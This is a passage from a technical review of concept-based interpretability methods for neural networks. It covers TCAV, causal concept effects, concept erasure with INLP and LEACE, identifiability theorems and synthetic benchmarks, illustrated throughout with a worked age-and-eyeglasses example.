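A variable can also meet the first condition under the wrong name. If a network predicts age from eyeglasses alone, its age prediction passes because it does not respond to age while the eyeglasses stay the same. By this definition, the prediction is a disentangled representation of eyeglasses. The user discovers the mistake only by turning the knobs or by applying the test of Suter and colleagues with age held fixed, which gives a distance of 0.8.

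Some mixing of variables is harmless. The same three authors proposed an earlier version of alignment in *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), where they noted that rotating a coordinate system gives another intuitive one. The 2023 definition therefore has a version for blocks of variables, which allows a machine to record an object's position as a distance and an angle, for example. Variables may mix within a block if a person can follow the result, which would be difficult if the block combined nose shape with sky colour. What a person can follow is a psychological question, which Marconato and colleagues suggest settling with user studies.

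They also distinguish the factors that produce an image from the concepts people use. An apple looks ripe partly because of biological processes that few people know about, whereas almost everyone understands "redness". Alignment can therefore also be defined between the machine's variables and one user's concepts, which suits words like "red" that users may understand differently.

Intervention also removes the conflict between requiring a representation of age to contain nothing about eyeglasses and requiring it to contain nothing extra. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage, in the bottleneck sense, after setting the unwanted factors independently of the rest. If a coin toss decided who wore glasses, it would be impossible to infer anything about glasses from the exact age label, but still possible to infer them perfectly from the pattern CAV's reading. A representation that met either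 requirement would then also meet the other.

### Effects on the output and edits inside the model

The same kind of intervention can measure what a concept does to a model's output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a concept C that is either present or absent as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

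where f(I) is the classifier's output for image I. This is the average output if every image had the concept, minus the average if none did. It requires no concept vector.

The hiring model subtracts half the age activation from the eyeglasses activation. Its output is on average 0.6 higher for older people than for younger ones because so many older people wear glasses. But making a person older without changing their glasses lowers the output by 1, so the causal concept effect of age is −1. The TCAV score along the pattern CAV had wrongly indicated that age raises the output. The causal concept effect can also mislead, because it is an average. It is zero for a concept that raises the output for half of the images and lowers it by the same amount for the other half.

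The effect also depends on how the concept is added to the image. Pasting the same picture of a car into every street scene is a different intervention from adding cars as they would naturally appear. To find the effect of "male" on a classifier for "doctor", Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor with a female doctor dressed and positioned the same way. They note that this assumes someone can change one concept without changing the others, and that the assumption might fail if concepts exclude each other, as colours do.

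For language models, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, apply the intervention to the activations instead of the input. They test whether a feature, such as a subspace of the activations, encodes one attribute of a thing separately from its other attributes. For a city, the attributes include its country, continent and language. The test runs the model on a sentence about Paris but replaces the feature's value with the one it has when the model reads about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". If it encodes only the continent, "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". With E for the original city, E′ for the city that supplies the new value and A for the target attribute, the two measures are

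Cause = P(output = A_E′)

Iso = the average of P(output = A*_E) over all other attributes A*.

The overall score is the mean of the Cause and Iso scores. A feature with no influence on the output gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso. Replacing everything the model encodes about Paris with what it encodes about another city would give 1 for Cause and 0 for Iso, if the two cities differed in every attribute. Both would have an overall score of 0.5.

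A perfect score may be impossible because some attributes entail others. For example, a city in Japan must be in Asia. If the model infers the continent from the country, a successful edit of the country will also change the continent, which will lower the Iso score. If the model stores the two separately, an edit could make it place Paris in both Japan and Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that no feature may reach 1 on both measures, and they regard such a failure as evidence of how the model organises its knowledge. A low score could also mean that the method was applied to the wrong part of the model, and a single score is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

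### Eyeglasses, grey hair and the causal graph

Eyeglasses are a convenient example because removing them does not change a person's age. Grey hair is harder to separate from age because ageing causes it. Dye can change hair colour while age stays fixed, but making a person older would usually change their hair too.

Marconato and colleagues discuss a similar case, a piece of metal that changes colour as it heats up. Heating the metal also changes its colour, so in an aligned representation the variables for temperature and colour both change. Changing the colour directly, for example with paint, should change only the colour variable. By the same reasoning, a representation of age should not change when hair is dyed, and a representation of grey hair should change with age only if the hair turns grey. The test is therefore the same whether or not age causes grey hair.

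The estimated effect of a concept on a model's output depends on which other concepts are assumed to change with it. Suppose that a hiring model subtracts one point for grey hair and ignores everything else, and that ageing turns the hair of 60% of applicants grey. Researchers represent their assumptions about causes in a causal graph, in which an arrow from age to grey hair means that age influences grey hair. If the graph includes this arrow, the effect of age on the output is −0.6 on average. This is the total effect, which is how much scores would change if applicants were older and their hair changed as a result. If the graph omits the arrow, hair stays the same when age changes, so the effect is zero. This is the direct effect, which is how much scores would change if applicants were older but their hair had not changed. An auditor investigating age discrimination would probably want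 the total effect, because a model that penalises grey hair mostly penalises older people. An engineer looking for the feature to correct needs to know that the direct effect is zero.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show how much can depend on this choice. They took a classifier that judges whether people in celebrity portraits are young, and asked how likely it would be to judge a person old if that person had been old. In their causal graph, ageing makes both grey hair and glasses more likely, and an image generator produces the altered faces. For one woman, the classifier still judged the aged face young if it had neither grey hair nor glasses, but old if it had either or both. The answer for her is the probability that ageing would give her at least one of the two, which is 0.121 in their causal model. If the concepts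 are instead treated as independent, ageing doesn't change her hair or whether she wears glasses, so the answer is zero, even with the same classifier and altered faces.

Over all the people whom the classifier judged young, the probability is almost the same with the graph (0.972) as with independent concepts (0.966), presumably because the other signs of age that the generator adds are usually enough. The difference is larger for makeup in a second classifier, which judges attractiveness. For young women without makeup whom it judged unattractive, the probability that makeup would reverse the judgement is 0.410 with the graph and 0.353 with independent concepts. The graph includes arrows from makeup to arched eyebrows and a pointy nose, so adding makeup can change how these look. If these arrows are correct, 0.353 is too low, because every causal model compatible with the graph and the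 data gives a probability between 0.401 and 0.442. The generated images are of limited quality, especially those with grey hair, which may have affected the classifiers' judgements.

Bjøru and colleagues could not determine the graph from the data alone, so they used a procedure in which a language model set the directions of the arrows. They then made age and gender independent in the graph, although the two are correlated in the portraits, reasoning that the correlation may come from how people selected the pictures. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling as shorthand for the effect of social expectations. Even the arrow from age to glasses is debatable, since older people often need glasses but can take them off. Bjøru and colleagues stress that the choice of graph determines how people should interpret the explanations.

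The effect of changing a concept also depends on which other concepts have labels. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a generator trained only on the label "young" may learn to add grey hair as part of ageing, whereas one that also has a label for grey hair is more likely to keep the two separate. The second generator would then make a person look older by adding wrinkles and any other signs of age that have no label of their own. If every visible sign of age had a label and the generator held them all fixed, making the person older could not change the photograph.

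### Features that make up a concept

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that for race and sex the difficulty is one of principle. They discuss graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, and arose overall because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. In the usual causal graph, sex influences the choice of department, and both influence admission. Pearl interprets the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. Separating that arrow from the indirect path requires assuming modularity, which means that one could change the mechanism behind one arrow without changing the others.

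Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption on religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow between "Catholic" and attending Mass on Sunday. Modularity implies that if all Catholics started attending a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this because Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or effect of it. They compare removing Mass from Catholicism to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion, not a different kind of water. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but it remains a Catholic practice. They argue that the view of mathematics as a male subject is likewise part of the social meaning of sex, so holding the choice of department fixed removes part of the thing whose effect is being measured.

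Their argument is about fairness research, but it also applies to Goyal and colleagues' doctor example. If clothing and hairstyle are part of gender as a social category, replacing a male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes changes only part of gender. A vector for "female" that encodes hairstyle and clothing would then not be entangled with other concepts, and removing hairstyle and clothing from it would leave a vector for something narrower, such as facial features.

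This reasoning has no clear limit. If mathematics is part of what it means to be male, then kitchens could be part of what it means to be female. The finding that "female" matters for the class "apron" could then hardly be wrong, even if the network responded only to kitchens. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers diagram what they think makes up a category, so that others can dispute what they include. They do not offer a complete list themselves. An auditor who accepts their argument would have to draw such a diagram before deciding whether a vector is entangled.

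Pearl defended causal definitions against earlier doubts about modularity by arguing that an intervention doesn't have to be physically possible, as long as the model defines it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that they object because changing part of a social category can turn it into a different category, not because the change is hard to carry out. Another reply comes from Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), which studies how a decision-maker's perception of a trait affects the decision, instead of changing the trait itself. This approach fits image classifiers well, because a classifier has access only to the image, and an experimenter can change any part of the image. But it doesn't settle which changes to the image count as changing perceived gender.

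Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race is socially constructed but conclude that researchers can study its effects by separating it into components. A Vox article that Wasow (2015) quotes in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these components. Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures their response, and the other uses differences within a racial group to measure the effect of a component that can change.

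*When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), a blog post that largely endorses this proposal, suggests that such studies may change only the conditions under which people encounter race, not race itself or its components. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* argues that the approaches of Greiner and Rubin, Sen and Wasow, and Kohler-Hausmann all fail to account for how researchers test for discrimination. Its example is a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out résumés with stereotypically black or white names. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often do not hold for race.

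Taking the concept apart is the most practical of these proposals for explaining a model, because an auditor can measure the effects of hair length, clothing and facial features separately without first deciding which of them belong to gender. But the separate effects need not add up to the effect of the whole. If a classifier responds only when long hair and a skirt appear together, adding either one to a picture that has neither will have no effect, so the auditor would also have to change features in combination.

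## What mathematical proofs allow and rule out

Whether any method can achieve the goals defined in the last two sections depends on the available data, which may be photographs alone, photographs with labels, or pairs of photographs that differ in a single concept. Several theorems set limits on what is possible in each case, and we can check most of them by hand with the simple age-and-eyeglasses example.

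### Photographs without labels

Some methods look for the generative factors of a dataset without using labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the factors cannot be identified from the images alone. They showed that, for two or more continuous and statistically independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though each new variable depends on every original factor.

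For example, two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow the standard normal distribution form a round cloud when plotted against each other. The cloud looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, so the rotated variables, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, are also independent and normal. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor until it is normal, rotate the cloud and undo the stretching. If f is the transformation from the original factors to the new ones, a process that makes images from z could equally make them from f(z) by first undoing f. A method that has only the images must return the same representation whether the factors are z or f(z), so if it is disentangled for one set, it is entangled for the other.

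The theorem covers only independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for correlated factors but did not prove it. It is easy to confirm for normal distributions. Suppose height and weight, each scaled to have variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8. If we replace weight with 1.6 times height minus weight, the new pair has the same variances and correlation, so we cannot tell from unlabelled images which pair is the real one.

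Correlation also causes errors in methods that search for independent factors. In the age-and-eyeglasses photographs, 90% of each age group fits the usual pattern (older with glasses or younger without), so age is exactly independent of whether a person fits it. A method that favors independent factors would therefore score age and "fits the pattern" higher than age and eyeglasses.

Learning a disentangled representation may still be possible in practice. Locatello and colleagues point out that real images may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method then relies on assumptions about the data that the images alone cannot confirm.

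### Concepts in a trained model's activations

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked when a method can find concepts in an existing model without labels. They assume that K factors z produce each image and that the model has K activations e, which are a linear mixture of the factors: e = Dz, where D is a matrix that can be inverted. The factors are identifiable if the method is guaranteed to find a matrix M for which

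Me = PSz,

where S rescales the factors and P changes their order. Even then, someone has to look at examples to work out which direction is age. Leemann and colleagues adapted two classical results to this setting and proved two new ones.

| Method | Condition on the factors | Other conditions | Allows correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The model encodes them in perpendicular directions | No |
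| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, with at most one normally distributed | None beyond e = Dz | No |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Each factor changes different pixels | Yes |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | The factors' effects on the pixels are perpendicular and vary unevenly in size | Yes |

PCA finds perpendicular directions whose readings are uncorrelated. If the factors are uncorrelated and have different variances, any other rotation would make the readings correlated, so PCA must return the factors. PCA fails in the noise-free age-and-eyeglasses layer because the clean readings are correlated. It returns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which both mix age and eyeglasses in equal parts. ICA seeks directions whose readings are fully independent. It relies on a 1994 theorem by Pierre Comon, which implies that mixtures of independent factors cannot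 be independent if at most one factor is normally distributed. ICA also fails for age and eyeglasses because the clean readings are not independent.

The two new results rely on how factors change an image, not on how often the factors occur together. DMA assumes that each factor affects its own set of pixels, which can differ between images. It also assumes a "faithful" encoder, which preserves the factors and does not respond to changes that no factor could cause. Under these assumptions, a clean reading responds only to its own factor's pixels, while a reading that mixed two factors would respond to both sets and overlap with another reading. Readings that respond to separate pixels must therefore be clean, however strongly the factors are correlated.

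IMA lets two factors change the same pixels, provided that the two patterns of change are perpendicular. This alone isn't enough, as Leemann and colleagues illustrate with a sky that could be split equally well into left and right halves or into upper and lower halves. IMA therefore also requires the relative sizes of the factors' effects to differ between at least two images.

Beards and eyeglasses come fairly close to meeting the DMA condition because they mostly change different parts of a face. Age and eyeglasses do not, because ageing also changes the skin around the eyes. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly meet either condition, and that results get worse the further the data depart from the conditions.

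### Why classifiers use features they do not need

An analyst who has age labels can train a classifier to find the direction for age. In the first age-and-eyeglasses example, the least-squares classifier used eyeglasses because the age unit was noisy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly.

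One proof shows that a max-margin classifier trained to detect a concept always gives some weight to other features if three conditions hold. The concept and the other features must occupy separate units, the concept's units alone must classify every example correctly, and the other features must correctly classify the examples nearest the boundary of a classifier that uses only the concept's units. The linear support vector machine that the original TCAV code uses by default is a max-margin classifier. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on examples that a flat boundary can separate.

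To see why, suppose that age is slightly more obvious in people who break the pattern. The age unit is 1.5 for older people without glasses, −1.5 for younger people with them, and still 1 or −1 for everyone else. The age unit alone classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Those examples are now the people who fit the pattern, whose eyeglasses also indicate their age. Turning the vector slightly towards eyeglasses therefore moves all of them further from the boundary. For a small angle θ, the gain is proportional to θ and the loss from using less of the age unit is proportional to θ², so a small turn always helps. The best vector is (1, 0.25), which increases the margin to 1.21.

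Balancing the photographs would not change this vector, because only the examples nearest the boundary determine it. Kumar and colleagues also show that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when the concept has only one unit. In the original noise-free layer, people who break the pattern are as close to the boundary as everyone else, so the max-margin vector is the clean one, (1, 0).

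As in the earlier example, removing a mixed vector can make a model use a concept it had ignored, and repeating the removal can make things worse. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a classifier for the concept, removes the classifier's direction from the activations and repeats. In the modified example, the first step removes (1, 0.25). A model that output the eyeglasses activation now outputs 0.94 times that activation minus 0.24 times the age activation. The remaining activations still predict age, so INLP trains another classifier and removes the only remaining direction, which leaves nothing in the layer.

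Kumar and colleagues proved that both problems are general. Under the same assumptions, the first step damages the other features in a way that later steps cannot repair, and enough steps can erase everything. They confirmed this on a synthetic text task, starting with a classifier that did not use the concept. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at every level of correlation they tried. Some explanations conclude that a model uses a concept if removing the concept lowers the model's accuracy, and they would have been wrong here. Stopping when accuracy first dropped did not solve the problem, since in one case it left a classifier whose output probability changed by about 25% when they changed the concept.

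Adversarial training has a related weakness. It trains a representation for the main task and penalises it if a second classifier can predict the concept from it, but that classifier's failure does not show that the concept is gone. Kumar and colleagues proved that some representations still depend on the concept even though the second classifier does no better on them than on a representation free of the concept. These representations can also have a larger margin on the main task, so training may favour them.

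### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which replaces repeated projection with a single formula. It changes the activations so that no linear predictor of the concept can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual losses for linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines.

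The guarantee relies on the fact that linear predictors cannot beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations, which is equivalent to the activations having zero covariance with the labels. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing each example's activations with its class average never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes all examples identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant. If the averages differ, logistic regression can improve on a constant guess by giving some weight to the difference.

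Many linear edits would make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

Here W whitens the activations, so that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The calculation below is for an older person with glasses, whose activations in the noise-free layer are (1, 1).

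1. Subtract the average activations, which are zero here.
2. Whiten the result, which gives about (0.75, 0.75).
3. Measure how far this point lies along the direction in which the whitened activations vary with age, which is (0.89, 0.45). The answer is 1 for every older person and −1 for every younger one.
4. Undo the whitening for this part alone, which gives (1, 0.8).
5. Subtract that from the original activations, which leaves (0, 0.2).

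The vector in step 4 is the pattern CAV for age. For any concept with two values, the least-squares classifier in effect determines how much LEACE subtracts, and the pattern CAV determines the direction. Projecting out the pattern CAV would also equalise the averages, but with a mean squared change of 1.78 instead of 1.64.

For every photograph, the age unit becomes zero and the eyeglasses unit becomes g − 0.8a. The eyeglasses unit's covariance with age is now 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, as the guarantee requires, but the unit still takes four different values.

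| Group | Share of photographs | g − 0.8a |
|---|---|---|
| Older, glasses | 45% | 0.2 |
| Older, no glasses | 5% | −1.8 |
| Younger, glasses | 5% | 1.8 |
| Younger, no glasses | 45% | −0.2 |

A non-linear classifier can therefore recover age perfectly by labelling 0.2 and −1.8 as "older" and the other two values as "younger". Even a single cut-off at zero gets age right for 90% of people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression would not find this cut-off, because the 10% of people it gets wrong lie nine times as far from zero and exactly cancel out the rest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking, that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal. In this example, a randomly chosen older person has a higher value than a randomly chosen younger person 81% of the time.

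The later layers of a neural network are non-linear, so they could in principle use information about the concept that LEACE leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier from detecting the concept without also destroying other information. LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the formula, and Naowarat and colleagues found that some information about the concept remained readable in new data.

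Erasing one of two correlated concepts can also make a model depend on the erased concept, even if every later step is linear. After LEACE erases age, the output of the model that depends only on eyeglasses becomes g − 0.8a. Its average output is then the same for older and younger people, but among people with glasses, the output is 0.2 for older people and 1.8 for younger ones. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing removal methods on a model that does not use the concept, to check that it still doesn't afterwards, and LEACE fails that test here.

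*Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure across the whole population from erasure within each group that shares a task label, such as everyone with glasses. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. SPLINCE would not help in the two-unit layer, because any linear edit that removes the covariance with age leaves only multiples of g − 0.8a.

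### Correlation hidden within a label

Hu and Chen support their warning about coarse labels such as "walking" with a proof. Suppose that half of all walks are strolls and half are brisk, and that one of two users accounts for three quarters of the strolls but only a quarter of the brisk walks. Within the label "walking", pace and identity then share 0.19 bits of information. If the activity representation exactly determines pace and the identity representation exactly determines the user, the two representations must share at least 0.19 bits, so forcing them to share none makes at least one of them lose information. The proof also applies to clusters that mix strolls with brisk walks, but splitting the strolls among several clusters causes no such loss.

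Hu and Chen also prove that the true representations of activity and identity are independent once the finer group, such as "stroll", is known. Their proof assumes a causal graph in which attributes can be correlated through common causes. This conditional independence is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient, because a representation that is always zero also satisfies it. Training must therefore also reward accurate predictions.

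In the graph, no attribute affects another, and Hu and Chen state that this assumption must strictly hold. It is reasonable for activity and identity, doubtful for age and eyeglasses, and false for age and grey hair. The argument about lost information does not need the assumption, because that argument depends only on how much information the attributes share. But without the assumption, their proof does not show that independence within the finer groups is the right goal.

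### What labels, pairs and full coverage add

Labels for both concepts allow a much stronger result, provided that the activations are a linear function of the concepts plus unrelated noise. The analyst can fit each activation to age and eyeglasses together, which credits age only with what eyeglasses do not explain. In the example, this changes the age vector from (1, 0.8) to

[(1, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0.8, 1)] / 0.36 = (1, 0).

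This works for any correlation except a perfect one, although stronger correlations require more photographs. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimate is 2.8 times what it would be with no correlation. The correction covers only labelled concepts, so if older people also smile less and nobody has labelled smiles, the age vector will still include smiling.

Labels also make it possible to hold the second concept fixed, for example by using only photographs of people without glasses. Kumar and colleagues get a clean classifier for comparison this way.

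Counterfactual pairs can also handle unlabelled features. If two photographs differ only in age, the difference between their activations is (2, 0), which is the clean direction. In a linear, noise-free layer, one perfect pair is enough to find this direction, however strongly age and eyeglasses are correlated in the population. Leemann and colleagues cite proofs for more general models that use sets of observations differing in only a few factors. In practice, the guarantee depends on the quality of the pairs. Kumar and colleagues expect good pairs to preserve the features needed for the main task, but warn that the pairs must be diverse and capture every aspect of the concept. For example, if the pairs show ageing only as wrinkles, the resulting vector will miss grey hair.

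When the data include every combination of concepts, the analyst can balance the concepts by weighting each combination equally. In the example, this means giving the four groups equal weight, even though two of them each make up only 5% of the photographs. LEACE then sets the age unit to zero without changing the eyeglasses unit. If every older person wore glasses and no younger person did, labels could not separate the two concepts. If only one combination is missing, the joint fit still works, but only under the assumption that age has the same effect on the activations with and without glasses.

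Covering every combination of concepts quickly becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. The 40 attributes in the celebrity portraits have more than a trillion combinations. An analyst can balance a few attributes but has to assume that the effects of the rest on the activations are additive.

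## Experiments on computer-generated images with known answers

When a TCAV score for a network trained on photographs looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the network or the method is at fault, because nobody knows exactly what the network relies on. Computer-generated images remove part of this uncertainty. The experimenter writes the rule for the right answer and so knows what a network must use to be accurate, although finding out whether it also relies on anything else takes a further test. The experimenter also decides how often two features occur together, can train otherwise identical networks at several levels of correlation, and can draw any missing combination of features.

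### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues built the Elements dataset for such experiments. Each image contains four objects that vary in shape, colour, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, and the network must report which of 69 combinations of two or three properties are present, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares". Stripes on one object and a triangle elsewhere do not count as a striped triangle, so the network has to work out which properties belong to the same object.

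In the three versions of Elements described earlier, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" grew more similar as the association between the two concepts became stronger. In the last version, red and triangle only occurred together, so the probe images for both concepts showed four red triangles. Vectors fitted to the same kind of image will be similar whatever the network has learned, so the probe images alone explain the similarity in this version.

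Nicolson and colleagues consider the high TCAV score for red in the class "striped triangles" misleading, because the network recognised every striped triangle in the test images. When every combination was equally likely, only stripes and triangles had scored high across several layers. The network's perfect accuracy suggests that it does not need red to recognise a striped triangle, since triangles could also be blue or green. But it does not show that the network ignores red. Every red shape in its training images was a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would never be wrong. Changing a striped blue square to red would settle the question. If the output for "striped triangles" rises, the network uses colour and the TCAV score is right.

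Nicolson and colleagues attribute the "not blue" and "not green" in the red vector to the network, which they think stores colours in opposing directions because a shape can have only one colour. The probe images could produce the same pattern even if the network stored each colour separately. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of three colours, and each unit measures the share of shapes with its colour. Random images average 1/3 on every unit, while the red probe images have 1 on the red unit and 0 on the other two. The difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so the pattern CAV for red points away from blue and green although no unit mixes colours. Its cosine with the vector for blue is −0.5. With six colours it would be −0.2, and Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in a larger version of Elements with six colours. In a network with such a layer, a class that depends only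 on blue would have a TCAV score of 0 for red, even though it does not use the red unit.

A vector can encode position in the same way. When all the striped shapes in the probe images were on the left, the vector represented stripes on the left. It scored high for the class "striped triangles on the left", whereas a vector fitted to stripes on the right often scored no higher than one fitted to random images.

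Some scores contradicted each other from one layer to the next, which an analyst who tests only one layer cannot notice. For the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both. For 23% of the 690 concept-class pairs in the simple version, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction of influence from the rest.

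### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

TCAV examines one concept at a time. ICON, a five-step method that Rane and colleagues developed mainly for auditing medical models, fits all the labelled concepts together and divides the variance of a layer's activations among them. It treats the outcome (the answer the network should predict) as one more concept.

1. Rescale every activation and every concept label to have mean 0 and variance 1.
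2. Find the weighted sum of the activations and the weighted sum of the labels that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract what each sum explains from its own set of variables and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and labels.
4. For each weighted sum of activations, rank the concepts by their squared weights in the matching sum of labels. The first concept gets all the variance it can explain, the second gets whatever it adds to the first, and so on.
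5. Add up each concept's variance over all the pairs and divide by the total variance of the layer.

Any variance left over counts as unexplained, so the scores and the unexplained share add up to 1. A large unexplained share means the list of concepts is incomplete or the layer encodes some concepts non-linearly.

The fourth step assigns variance that two correlated concepts could both explain. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that which concept it belongs to cannot be determined from the data. They assign it to the stronger one by convention, because this reduces false alarms when an auditor screens many concepts.

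Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small images of shapes from 16 attributes. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the image. Two of the 15 also affected the outcome, which made them possible shortcuts for the network. Of the other 85 concepts, 60 were correlated with one of the 15 at a strength of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, 22 were unrelated to everything, and three affected only the outcome. The correct importance of all 85 is zero because they do not affect the images the network receives. For each of the 15, they measured how much the network's average activations changed when they set the concept to each of its values. This is a better standard than the class rules of Elements because it measures what each network had learned.

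The researchers trained 90 networks and gave every method the same 30 concepts, with 500 images for each. The error is the share of importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts, after its scores are rescaled to add up to 1. At the two hidden layers examined, ICON's median errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven rival methods. At the output, partial R², an ordinary regression measure, did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

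The methods differed most on irrelevant concepts that were merely correlated with something in the image. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from the activations, and its accuracy serves as the concept's importance score. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probes' scores for these irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's grew by at most a fifth. ICON's error also levelled off at about 250 labelled images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to do as well at the last hidden layer.

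Rane and colleagues note that part of the error for probes and CAVs comes from a difference in scale, because the scores from these methods are not shares of variance. This does not explain why ICON had lower error than the best of the other methods at the hidden layers, since those methods do measure variance. Still, ICON's error of 0.34 means that it assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concepts.

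### When the weaker correlate is the one in use

The simulation suits ICON's rule for shared variance. The 15 concepts that affect the image are independent of one another, and each irrelevant concept is connected to the image only through one of them, with a correlation of at most 0.6. When both concepts in such a pair are on the list, the one that affects the image should therefore be more strongly related to the activations, and giving it the shared variance is correct.

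In the age-and-eyeglasses example, the two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, and the model's output is the noise-free eyeglasses activation, so it ignores age. With exact labels, ICON ranks eyeglasses first at the output and assigns it all of the output's variance. If 15% of the eyeglasses labels are wrong, their correlation with the output falls to 0.7. Age, at 0.8, is then the stronger correlate, so ICON assigns it the shared variance. The table compares ICON with three other methods that treat the shared variance differently.

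| Method | Who gets the shared variance | Age, exact labels | Eyeglasses, exact labels | Age, faulty labels | Eyeglasses, faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | Both concepts in full | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Shapley R² | Half each | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Partial R² | Neither | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| ICON | The stronger concept | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

With exact labels, ICON is the only one of the four methods that is completely right. With faulty labels, it assigns seven times as much importance to age, which the model doesn't use, as to eyeglasses, the only thing the model uses. Age overtakes eyeglasses once more than 10% of the eyeglasses labels are wrong. A coarse or subjective label would have the same effect. The auditor can at least tell from the unexplained share, 0.27, that something is missing.

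Something similar can happen with the outcome. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two independent shortcuts and has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome in the auditing data. Each shortcut has a correlation of only 0.71 with the output, so the outcome comes first and receives 64% of the variance. The two shortcuts share the remaining 36%, although they determine the output completely. An auditor would be wrong to take the outcome's share as a sign of genuine skill. The ToyBrains networks were right only about 76% of the time, so this effect was probably weak there. It would be stronger for a more accurate model.

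At a hidden layer, ICON measures what the layer contains, which may differ from what the rest of the network uses. If a layer has two identical age units and one eyeglasses unit, but the output depends only on eyeglasses, ICON assigns about 94% of the layer's variance to age. Changing age and eyeglasses separately, as Rane and colleagues did to find the correct answers in ToyBrains, would give 67% for age and 33% for eyeglasses. Neither result would show that the output depends only on eyeglasses. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers up to the output and confirming any suspicion with a separate test. This advice matters most when two concepts are strongly correlated and one has poor labels.

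### Learning factors from correlated images

ICON and TCAV analyse networks that are already trained. Other research trains networks to separate the generative factors from the start, usually without labels. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone cannot identify the factors, but their proof covered only independent factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when two factors are correlated.

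They used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers, here called codes, and reconstruct the image from them. The models assume that the codes are independent. Träuble and colleagues proved that if the factors are correlated, such a model can match the distribution of its training images only if the codes are entangled. Their example is foot length and body height. If one code held only foot length and another only height, and the two varied independently, the model would generate many tall people with tiny feet. The training images contain few such people, so a model with mixed codes fits them better, and training pushes the models towards entanglement.

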